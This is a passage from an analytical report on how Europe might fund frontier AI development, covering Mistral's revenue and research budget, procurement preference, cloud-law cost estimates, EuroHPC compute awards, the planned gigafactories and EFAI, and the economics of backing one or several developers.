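If 31% of sales is available for research, a developer would need about €53 billion in revenue to pay for a €16 billion model generation. A fast follower one year behind would need €10 billion to €15 billion in revenue, if its whole research budget shrank as much as the cost of repeating a training run. These amounts grow with the cost of training, by a factor of 2.4 or 3.5 a year. Mistral's target implies that its sales are growing about 2.7-fold a year, barely faster than the lower rate.

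Mistral already spends much more on research than its revenue can cover. Mensch told the inquiry that the company was putting €1 billion into research and development in 2026. If it earns about €580 million this year, in line with the estimate above, a 31% share of that would provide €180 million, and investors would have to cover the other €820 million or so. This fits Mensch's statement that September's €3 billion of equity should support growth into 2027.

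His plan for a gigawatt of capacity also depends on finding customers. By his ratio, that capacity should bring in about $20 billion a year. To grow from $1 billion to that level by the end of 2030, Mistral would have to slightly more than double its sales every year for four years.

### What customers get for their money

Forbes Croatia's *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo* reports that in April 2026 Mistral's best model performed worse on one popular benchmark than a version of Claude released nine months earlier. Customers still paid for Mistral because they wanted engineers who would install the system for them and independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

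*Sovereign AI*, a slide deck from the consultancy McKinsey (Schaubroeck, 2026), lists those buyers' fears as one-sided price increases, a shutdown for political reasons and exposure to foreign law. The main legal worry is the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored in Europe. Running an open-weight model in the customer's own building deals with most of these risks, because the data stays there too.

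According to Mint, Mensch told reporters that customers also expect better models a year from now, and that Mistral can guarantee this only by training its own. That guarantee depends on the company's funding.

Free Chinese models, which are often better and cheaper than Mistral's, are the strongest limit on this demand. A company that runs one on its own machines also gets control and local hosting. Mensch replies that Chinese developers rarely work directly with companies outside China, that their upgrade schedules are unclear and that Beijing could restrict exports. These are good reasons not to rely on future Chinese models, but a company can keep using one it already runs.

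Mensch has also argued that running a Chinese model on Mistral's own infrastructure doesn't create much dependency. If he is right, Mistral's customers are partly paying for hosting and engineering, which a European cloud company could sell without training any models.

American suppliers are competing for the same customers. Amazon, for instance, offers a European cloud that it keeps separate from its other regions, although the CLOUD Act still applies to the company. So far the Americans have been winning. Schaubroeck shows European providers' share of the cloud market falling from about 27% in 2017 to around 15% in recent years. One sign of change is that Gartner research, cited in ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, found a fifth of European workloads moving to local clouds. But BCG's *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe’s Technology Strategy*, based on a survey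 in April and May 2026, describes a fragmented picture in which companies broadly agree that sovereignty matters. Contracts are better evidence than companies' survey answers, which do not commit them to buying anything.

### Proposals to guarantee demand

Long contracts would bring Mistral revenue and make it easier to borrow. Mensch told the inquiry that some private customers sign for five or seven years, and that Mistral would pay more for sites and electricity if it had more demand. He also denied that AI is a bubble, arguing that the whole industry is short of supply. The industry can be short of supply while Mistral needs more demand, because a shortage of the best models doesn't necessarily bring orders to a company with weaker ones.

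He asked for public spending to go through European AI companies and fund research in Europe, and for it to be concentrated instead of spread across scattered subsidies. He also wanted a more unified European market, faster permits for data centres and reserved electricity capacity.

Mensch argued that new rules favour large companies, which can afford the compliance staff and have more lobbyists in Brussels, and he did not ask for protective regulation. Mistral's head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, did support a European preference in public procurement, which would favour European suppliers when public bodies buy. She called it an imperfect way to create opportunities and wanted the rules to exclude companies under foreign control, even those with a European subsidiary.

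Mensch's figures for the size of this market need checking. He put public demand at nearly 50% of Europe's GDP, which is close to all government spending, including pensions and civil servants' pay. Purchases from suppliers are about 14% of the EU's GDP, or €1,800 billion a year, according to France Industrie (2026), an industry lobby that supports a European preference. Mensch first expected Europe to spend about €1 trillion a year on AI within three to four years. He later spoke of €8 trillion, based on €10,000 for each of 400 million people, but that comes to €4 trillion, and the 400 million would include many people who don't work.

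Most public purchasing is for things other than software. The French inquiry's final report found that about €1.5 billion a year of public software spending benefits companies from outside Europe, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. If Mistral won a tenth of that, it would gain €150 million a year in sales and, on the assumptions above, less than €50 million for research. Such contracts might make it easier to borrow, but France alone can't buy enough software to pay for a frontier model.

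EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, and Mensch took part. The preparatory note included the question of how public-sector demand could support a European AI market, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet. The leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027.

On 3 December 2026 Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a pact among Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Mistral will develop computing capacity with ASML, work on low-emission aircraft with Airbus, and build models for vehicle design and safety simulations with BMW and Siemens.

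The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could raise Europe's GDP by up to €150 billion a year by 2030–2035. This is a forecast of wider economic benefits, not committed spending. The announcement gave no purchase volumes, and Airbus, ASML and BMW were already Mistral customers. The pact is weak security for a loan until the partners sign contracts.

### Objections on price and quality

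A preference for European suppliers helps those suppliers mainly when buyers would otherwise have chosen someone else. The buyer may then pay more or get a worse product. The quality gap between AI models is currently large, with Mistral Large 4 far behind the best American model.

Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025), a study made with Google Cloud, estimates that generative AI could raise the EU's GDP by €1,200 billion after ten years with the most powerful tools, but by only €400 billion with weaker ones. The €800 billion difference is unrelated to the €800 billion that Keynes mentions for building a frontier model.

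Google sells the tools that an EU-only policy would exclude. The estimate also measures the effect of the whole economy losing full access to advanced AI, whereas a procurement rule for public bodies would do much less damage. The objection is stronger in particular cases, such as when a hospital or tax office has to give up a better system.

Guaranteed sales could also make a supplier complacent. Mensch himself told the inquiry that Europe must keep competition very strong. One safeguard would be to make European suppliers compete for a budget reserved for them, and let buyers look elsewhere if no bid is good enough.

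### What the €115 billion and €18 billion count

The two best-known figures in this argument are estimates of what one proposed law would cost, mainly to organisations that use cloud services. They are often quoted as rival prices for "sovereign AI", but neither is an estimate of the cost of training European models.

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It would set sovereignty requirements for cloud services that public bodies use. Article 31 would let the Commission extend those requirements to private companies in critical sectors such as banking, energy, transport and health.

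CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, to estimate the cost from 2027 to 2036. InfoCom gives the breakdown of ECIPE's central estimate:

| Cost over ten years | € billion |
|---|---|
| Moving applications and rewriting software | 79.1 |
| Higher cloud prices | 34.0 |
| Delayed benefits of digitisation | 1.9 |
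| Total | 115.0 |

Private companies would bear about €80 billion and public budgets €33.3 billion. The total depends heavily on ECIPE's assumptions that 20% of the affected computing would have to meet the law's two strictest levels and that Article 31 would apply to 25% of the private cloud use it could cover. The total drops to €35.6 billion with narrower application and rises to €233 billion with broader application. The Commission could therefore avoid much of the cost by rarely using Article 31.

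The €18 billion is the Commission's upper estimate for the same law, also over ten years, according to TechRadar's *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*. ECIPE argues that this estimate leaves out direct costs to public budgets, the cost of rewriting software and the effects on private companies. How the Commission reached €18 billion is less clear. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* describes a working document that puts the cost of moving systems and setting up a shared public cloud at €820 million to €4.4 billion, so the upper estimate presumably includes other costs.

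CCIA wants an exemption from country screening for "trusted international partners", which would include its own members. Their commercial interest is a reason to check ECIPE's assumptions, but programs written for one company's cloud often do need rebuilding before they can run on another's, as ECIPE says. European developers would receive little of the money spent on rebuilding, since most of it would go on programming, testing and retraining.

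Critics reply that dependence is expensive too. Spread over ten years, ECIPE's estimate of the cost of switching comes to €11.5 billion a year, and Europeans already pay American cloud companies well over that, according to Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe*. A study cited at another Assemblée nationale hearing puts European companies' spending on American cloud services and software at €265 billion a year. But those payments buy services that customers use, so they can't simply be set against the cost of switching. It is fairer to compare that cost with the damage from future price rises and interruptions like the one in June 2026, but ECIPE put no value on avoiding them.

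## Public grants, supercomputers and joint laboratories

When the EU and its member states help AI developers without buying their products or shares, they mostly do so by giving them time on public supercomputers, which covers part of the developers' research costs. The EU and its member states also plan two larger schemes that would bring in private money, a set of "AI gigafactories" and a joint laboratory, but neither has started operating.

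| Scheme | Who pays | What the recipient gets | For how long | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | EU and the project's partners | €37.4 million budget and more than 10 million chip-hours | Three years from February 2025 | Open models for all official EU languages |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EU and countries that own the supercomputers | Up to 2.5% of their capacity | One year | Open model with at least 400 billion parameters |
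| AI gigafactories | EU, member states and private consortia | Orders for compute worth up to €10 billion, of which about €2 billion is firm | Five years of payments | Control from within the EU |
| European Future AI Initiative | Companies and seven EU countries | €800 million, partly in kind, and perhaps 100 million chip-hours a year | Five years | Non-profit research and open science |

### Time on public supercomputers

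The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. It reports that it has ordered 12 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). They serve scientists, public bodies and companies. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", a €2.6 billion investment spread across 16 countries. These centres give start-ups and small companies free support.

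The most powerful EuroHPC machine for AI is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put its AI computing capacity at that of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, has 13,800 GB300 chips in its data centre near Paris, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Mistral therefore probably has more AI computing power at this one site than JUPITER provides, and it would have to share JUPITER with other users.

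*Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, predicted that EuroHPC would be of little use to companies training frontier models, because public machines would be smaller than those of the big technology companies, no company would get a large enough share of them, and the leading European developers already had their own compute. The size of EuroHPC's awards supports the second point, and Mistral's compute purchases since then support the third.

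OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, is building open language models for Europe. Its €37.4 million budget, of which the EU pays €20.6 million, goes mainly on staff, so the project has had to apply separately for compute. In May 2025 it won 1.5 million chip-hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI for one year (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), enough to run 171 chips continuously. That month, OpenEuroLLM and a related project, EuroLLM, also jointly won 3 million chip-hours on Italy's Leonardo to generate training data in 40 languages, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025).

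A common rule of thumb shows what such awards can pay for:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

In its first year, OpenEuroLLM trained models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mixture of languages (OpenEuroLLM, 2026). By the formula, each needed about 5 × 10²² operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically gets about 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Each model would take about 33,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 100,000 on LUMI's older chips. The LUMI award would be enough to train about 15 of them.

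A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 130 times as many operations, or about 13 million chip-hours on LUMI. In its first year, OpenEuroLLM had enough compute for its experiments but not for a model of that size. In December 2025 it received more than 10 million additional chip-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and Spain's MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), equivalent to about 570 chips running continuously for the project's two remaining years. That should be enough for one fairly large model, but Mistral used more than half as many chip-hours, on newer chips, for the final run of Large 4 alone.

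### One winner for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission took a more concentrated approach with the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, launched on 13 February 2026, which offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

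In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Brussels Times reports that the consortium's open model will have more than 400 billion parameters and work in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn, founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, supplies AI to banks, governments and defence customers, and its investors include the Emirati company G42. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, entrants also had to commit to following the EU's AI Act and the open-science rules of the EU's research programme.

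EuroHPC has not published the award in chip-hours. If its other machines add about 16,000 H100-equivalents to JUPITER's 24,000, 2.5% of the 40,000 total is 1,000 chips. Over a year, these would provide 8.8 million chip-hours, worth $13 million to $26 million at the rental prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. This is roughly the size of OpenEuroLLM's December 2025 award, although EUROPA has to use its award within a year.

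The computing time is enough to train a model of the required size. DeepSeek's V3 is larger, at about 670 billion parameters, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. It needed so few because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Commission encouraged entrants to use this design.

But parameter count is a poor measure of ability, and 8.8 million chip-hours is not much for a whole research programme. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute. At those shares, EUROPA could use only 0.8 million to 2 million chip-hours for its final run, less than DeepSeek used in 2024. It could use more if it skipped experiments, as fast followers do, or added its own compute. The award alone is far too small for EUROPA to show that Europe "can match the best", as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission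 vice-president, said it would.

Mistral's data centre near Paris is many times larger than 2.5% of EuroHPC, so the aicentral article can't be right that this share is more than any European private company has built for itself.

Choosing one winner made sense for an award of this size. If the Commission had split it equally among four developers, each would have had 2.2 million chip-hours, too few to repeat even V3's final run. But EUROPA has no competitor within the scheme, so a failed run or a poor design choice would leave the Commission with nothing. The language requirement adds to the risk because several official EU languages have little digital text, and a larger model doesn't make up for missing data.

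### The seven planned gigafactories

The EU's planned gigafactories are data centres with at least three times JUPITER's AI computing power. The Commission wants up to seven and opened a call for tenders on 30 July 2026. It expects up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
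| First phase: minimum size | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| First phase: EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Second phase: minimum size | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Second phase: extra EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states have to at least match the EU's money. The EU's payments for the first phase total €1 billion, and the matching national money brings the firm public commitment to about €2 billion. The other €8 billion depends largely on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which member states have yet to agree on.

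Under the tender specifications, the EU and the member states provide this money by ordering compute in advance, not through construction grants. They pay over five years, starting when the site is ready. The private consortium must finance the building, most of the chips and the running costs, which total at least €4–5 billion per site. The public order helps the consortium borrow, much as advance sales of compute help Mistral borrow. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky.

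The EU's payments also can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €200 million in the first phase, a large site would have to spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment.

At €2 per chip-hour, the committed €2 billion would buy 200 million chip-hours a year for five years, or about 23,000 chips running continuously. This would give the public sector roughly the capacity of a second JUPITER, spread over seven sites. Between 40% and 50% of the computing time at each site would go to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. At a large site, that would leave about 2,700 chips for building and training models. A developer could use them to train a model like Mistral Large 4, but not a current frontier model. The consortium only has to make its best effort to provide enough chips at once for an exceptionally large training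 run.

Developers can also pay commercial prices to rent the capacity that the public sector doesn't buy. The gigafactories would increase the supply of chips in Europe and might lower those prices, but they wouldn't give developers money to rent the capacity.

The company that leads each consortium must be under EU control, and the site's core operations and data must stay in the EU. Large customers, which may include American cloud companies, are exempt from some of these rules for the capacity they rent. Most of the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia.

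### What companies have bid

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline has moved several times.

| Announced | Deadline for medium-sized sites | Deadline for large sites |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| Late November | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

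The Commission had received no bids when it announced the first extension, according to sources quoted in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. For technical reasons, EuroHPC cancelled every draft and bid in its system on 5 November and asked bidders to resubmit them (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). No submitted bid had become public by early December.

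The reasons for the delays are more worrying than the missing bids. EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized sites because governments needed more time to approve their share of the money. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for it, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. For large sites, the bidders needed more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Indian Express also blames a dispute among member states over how much to spend on competitiveness in the next EU budget.

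Several groups have said they intend to bid or are considering it. Telefónica leads a Spanish consortium that includes the national government, Santander and Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group that also includes the British cloud company Nscale. It also describes AION, a consortium that includes the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad. Deutsche Telekom is interested but has doubts about the economics.

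In the Czech Republic, the infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace has already signed up Multiverse and Germany's Polarise to use tens of megawatts between them. Jan Kavalírek, the project manager at České Radiokomunikace, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional. The company is still building a large data centre near Prague, which could become a gigafactory if its bid succeeds.

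Most of the known candidates are telecoms, cloud and infrastructure companies, which know how to build and run data centres but need other companies to use the capacity. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) cites an analysis by Julia Christina Hess and Felix Sieker, who argue that a gigafactory needs either one or two very large AI developers as customers or a great many smaller users. Europe has too few large developers, and Mistral is building its own sites.

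Open Future, a European think tank, fears that the gigafactories will either stand partly empty or rent their space to large foreign companies. If they rent to foreign companies, European taxpayers would be subsidising the companies on which the EU wants to depend less. Compute was scarce in late 2026, so partly empty sites seem less likely. Foreign customers are a real possibility, and the tender explicitly allows them.

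### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. It is to be a non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs more compute than a university can provide. Its planned subjects include models of the physical world ("world models"), simulation, new learning methods and tools for scientists. Investors don't avoid world models completely, since AMI Labs, a private company in Paris, already works on them.

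According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first stage will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Group's IT division, have committed €800 million over five years. Libnanews reports that this contribution combines cash, compute and engineers' time, and that the partners have not disclosed the cash share. A chip maker can value donated compute at its market price, which is higher than the company's cost of providing it. If all €800 million were cash, it would be €160 million a year, or 16% of what Mistral planned to spend on research and development in 2026.

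The seven governments are separately considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years. They have not yet reserved this time or named the machines that would provide it. The contribution would keep about 11,400 chips running constantly, which is 11 times the estimated award to EUROPA and more than a quarter of EuroHPC's estimated capacity today. The governments may therefore struggle to provide it before new machines arrive, such as the French supercomputer Alice Recoque, due in 2027.

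If the chips are H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Older chips like LUMI's would perform about a third as many, and the newest chips could perform more than twice as many.

The comparison with a frontier run is rough because American developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply that its final run in 2024 used between 86 million and 396 million H100-hours. A full year of EFAI's compute would fall near the bottom of that range. If frontier runs have since grown fivefold a year, EFAI's yearly total would be 1% to 5% of a current run. The share may be higher, because OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, or lower in practice, because the laboratory will divide its compute among several projects.

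EFAI is therefore too small to compete with OpenAI, and its founders have not asked it to. The Centre for Future Generations proposed €30–35 billion over three years for its AI version of CERN, roughly 30 times EFAI's announced funding. However, 11,400 chips would be far more than European academics have had so far for experiments with new kinds of models. The laboratory could help private developers if it found a cheaper way to train models or its researchers founded companies.

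The founders have yet to settle the licences, which will partly determine how much developers benefit. They promise open science but also want the laboratory to produce start-ups, which may prefer to keep their best results private. A new public consortium will own the laboratory and provide its compute, while the laboratory's management will choose the projects. Operations are due to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

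### From €200 billion to €1 billion

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Of this, €150 billion was a private pledge that depended on simpler EU rules. The amounts under public control have shrunk at each later stage.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €200 billion | The whole announcement of February 2025 |
| €150 billion | Private pledge over five years |
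| €50 billion | The Commission's part, drawn from existing programmes and probably national budgets |
| €20 billion | The portion of the €50 billion meant for gigafactories |
| €10 billion | Maximum public money in the gigafactory tender of July 2026 |
| €5 billion | The EU's half of that maximum |
| €1 billion | EU money available before the next budget begins in 2028 |

Open Future treats the €4.12 billion that an EU regulation of January 2026 assigned to EuroHPC as the EU's contribution to the gigafactories. This is hard to reconcile with the €1 billion in the tender. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation had already given it about €3.1 billion, so the €4.12 billion is probably its total EU funding for 2021–2027, including roughly €1 billion added for gigafactories.

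Warso argues that the Commission habitually presents old money as new. In April 2026 the Commission celebrated €1 billion of funding to help companies and public bodies adopt AI, mostly from two existing programmes. In 2018 it had already set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from the same two programmes. Warso concedes that the Commission can't create new budgets by itself. It can only move money within the seven-year budget that governments and the Parliament have approved, though doing so does change what the EU supports.

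Much public grant money does not reach AI developers in useful amounts. One recent set of EU calls spread €221.8 million over 15 topics, including quantum photonics, navigation sensors and virtual worlds. Each topic received an average of about €15 million, to be divided among its winners. Grants of this size may produce good research, but they are too small to pay for a general-purpose model.

In its defence, the Commission argues that public money should start projects that private investors will mostly pay for. Virkkunen told AP that access to this much computing power was "a strategic necessity". The Commission also warned in a June 2026 report that continued reliance on American suppliers would expose European data to foreign authorities and put services at risk of interruption. Anthropic had to switch off its two strongest models that same month, so the risk of interruption is real.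 It is not yet known whether €2 billion of firm orders is enough to attract €20 billion of private money. The bids due on 30 December will be the first evidence.

After the EU summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said that "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion of investment and promised a financing proposal, according to The Brussels Times. She did not present the figure as the cost of building frontier models, and "tech sovereignty" usually covers chips, cloud services and networks as well as AI. The estimate came with no breakdown, time period or funding. The €30 billion planned for the gigafactories would cover 6% of it, and the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would cover another 10% if it reaches its full €50 billion.

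### After the first award

A developer needs a successor to its model within about a year, and the Grand Challenge award lasts only one year. If EUROPA received its compute soon after winning in June 2026, the award will run out in the second half of 2027. The gigafactories may not be ready by then. EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and each consortium then has up to 18 months from signing its contract to open its site, so some sites could open as late as the second half of 2028. EUROPA would have to win another award, find customers or raise private capital to keep going in the meantime.

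Publishing the model openly makes this harder, but Domyn could charge for installing and adapting it, as Mistral does. It already has customers in regulated industries, and a good first model would help it sell to them and attract investors. A mediocre one would leave it more dependent on public support.

Longer awards solve only part of the problem if their size stays fixed. Suppose EFAI receives 100 million chip-hours in each of its five years, and each chip-hour does 1.5 times as much work as the year before. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, EFAI's compute relative to the frontier will be less than a hundredth as large in the fifth year as in the first. If frontier growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, it will be about an eighth as large. This may not matter much to a research laboratory, but a developer that depended on a fixed allocation would fall further behind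 with every generation of models.

The gigafactory contracts come closest to a lasting commitment. They run for up to six and a half years, and the EU could contribute four times as much to the second phase as to the first. But most of that increase depends on a budget that does not exist yet, and the contracts are with data-centre operators rather than AI developers.

One-off awards can therefore pay for a model, a dataset or a promising line of research, but not for a series of frontier models. To support a series, the EU would have to promise before the first award ended that a larger one would follow, provided the developer met agreed targets. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a developer that needs €20 million of compute in the first year would need about €660 million in the fifth.

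## One large developer or several competitors

A government that promises to fund several generations of models can keep the promise for longer if it backs one developer rather than five, but it has no alternative if that developer fails. Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s, when the US Air Force needed to know how many rival designs to pay for. The better choice depends mainly on how much each attempt costs and how uncertain its result is.

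### How many developers a market can support

A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover by leaving the market. Most of the cost of training a model is sunk, because hardly anyone would buy the results of old experiments. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that such costs limit how many companies a market can support. The limit is much tighter when companies compete by spending more.

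Suppose that customers spend S a year on a product, N identical companies share the market, and each has to pay a fixed cost F to take part. In a standard model of this kind of competition, each company earns S/N² before paying F. New companies enter until nothing is left over, so

N = √(S/F)

If the market size S is €100 billion and the entry cost F is €4 billion, the market supports five companies. If S grows to €400 billion and F stays the same, it supports ten. This applies to industries where technology fixes the cost of entry, such as the price of one efficient factory. In industries where companies win customers by outspending each other on research or advertising, F rises with the market. If F also quadruples, the larger market still supports five companies, and if F rises sixteenfold, it supports two.

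In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared industries where companies escalate their spending with industries where they don't, and confirmed most of Sutton's predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in the industries with escalating spending, and it fell more slowly as the market grew.

Frontier AI is an extreme case of escalating spending. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that rising costs are quickly reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. This pushes AI towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two. They also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model does research faster and so builds the next model sooner.

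The evidence since then is mixed. When Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market.

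One reason is that market size (S) has been growing too. Anthropic's revenue, for instance, has risen much faster than published estimates of training costs. Another is that developers learn from each other. Senyuta and Zigic's *Managing Spillovers* extends Sutton's model to industries where rivals benefit from each other's research. As these benefits grow, the minimum level of concentration falls, eventually to zero, because a company gains less from outspending its rivals if they can soon copy the result.

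Sutton's limit applies to a whole market, and the market for AI models is worldwide. That market could support six developers without any of them being European, so the theory is a weak argument for having exactly one developer in Europe. The case for a single developer depends more on how little money Europe has to divide among several.

### Duplicated experiments, researchers and chips

Two developers working on similar models will repeat many of each other's experiments. This duplication is expensive because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A single developer could run each experiment once.

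Some duplication is worth paying for, however. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that repeated efforts raise the chance that somebody succeeds, but that competing companies tend to duplicate too much. Publishing failed experiments would avoid some of the waste without merging the developers. Companies rarely want to publish their failures, so a funder would have to require it.

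The shortage of researchers is another reason to favor one large developer. According to Korinek and Vipra, people who can build frontier models want to work with good colleagues and plenty of compute, so a new developer has to pay extra to hire them away. Training more researchers takes years. Three European developers would bid against each other for the same few people, and each might end up with too small a team.

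European researchers can move to American companies, and a single employer at home would give them less choice. Some would rather leave than work for a chief executive they disagree with. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disliked its commercial direction. If Europe had only one developer, a similar group would have to move abroad or found a start-up.

Merging European developers would strengthen their bargaining power over chips less than one might expect. Nvidia held an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre AI chips in early 2024, so it had little need to compete for a European order. Even a merged developer with three times as many chips as Mistral's main site would have less than a tenth of the number that Musk claims for SpaceX's Colossus 2. Governments can also buy chips together and let separate developers use them, as the EU already does with its supercomputers.

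### What dividing the money costs

The cost of dividing a budget is easiest to express as a delay. Suppose the budget needed to compete grows g-fold a year, and k developers share a fixed sum equally. Each receives 1/k of the money. That share would have been enough t years ago, where gᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

| Developers sharing the money | Delay at g = 2.4 | Delay at g = 3.5 |
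|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 0.55 years |
| 3 | 1.25 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

The delay is shorter when costs grow faster, because a third of today's budget was a full budget more recently. Faster growth also means that the developer will need much more money next year.

Better chips reduce the delay further, because they let the developer repeat an old run for less than it originally cost. With g replaced by 1.49g to account for this, the delay for three developers is about ten months at the lower growth rate and eight months at the higher one.

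Even eight months is a long delay when open-weight models can be only six or seven months behind closed ones. A European developer that starts level with the frontier and then loses eight months would be selling a model about as good as one customers can download for free.

The formula also assumes that the undivided budget would be enough to fund a frontier developer. Mistral's research budget of €1 billion for 2026 is about a sixteenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. By the same calculation, Mistral is spending what OpenAI spent two to three years before 2025. Dividing Mistral's budget among three developers would add roughly another year to that gap.

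### What several attempts are worth

The case for several developers starts from uncertainty. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for the US Air Force, Nelson modelled when it is worth developing rival designs at the same time, and he developed the argument in a 1961 journal article. Parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

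If each of three developers has an independent chance p of success, all three fail with probability (1 − p)³. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

If a single well-funded developer has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts do better when each has more than about a 21% chance. At 30% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, and at 15% each it is 39%.

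So the choice depends on whether a developer with a third of the money has more than two-fifths of the chance of success it would have with all of it. If the aim is to match the best American model, it probably doesn't, because a delay of about a year almost guarantees failure. If the aim is to find a more efficient way to train models, a small team with a few hundred chips may have nearly as good a chance as a large one. Small experiments meet Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap, but a frontier training run doesn't, because it costs almost as much as the finished product.

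*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reached a similar result by a different method. It simulated projects in which a few successes are worth far more than the rest, as is common in research. The best number of attempts fell as the cost of each attempt rose.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but European developers' attempts would not be, because the developers read the same papers and are likely to choose the same approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that a scientific problem and the possible ways of attacking it are often both public knowledge. Mistral Large 3, for example, closely follows the design that DeepSeek published for its V3 model. If that design had reached a dead end, every developer using it would have been stuck at the same time.

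Shared suppliers have the same effect. Three European developers would probably all buy Nvidia chips, and an American export ban would stop all three from getting more.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared problem makes every developer fail. The chance of any success is then at most 60%, however many developers try. For three developers to have a better chance of at least one success than a single developer with a 50% chance, each needs a 27% chance, instead of the 21% needed if their risks were independent. If the shared risk is 45%, each needs 30%. A funder can reduce the shared risk by choosing teams with different methods, but it has less control over who makes the chips.

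Backing several developers protects against choosing the wrong one, even if their efforts are not independent. In November 2023 Germany's Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding, much of it research grants and future orders, while Mistral had raised only €105 million. A government looking for a European champion that month could easily have picked Aleph Alpha, which later gave up training large general models. The Commission accepted this risk when it chose EUROPA as the only winner of its Grand Challenge.

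### Competition, innovation and prices

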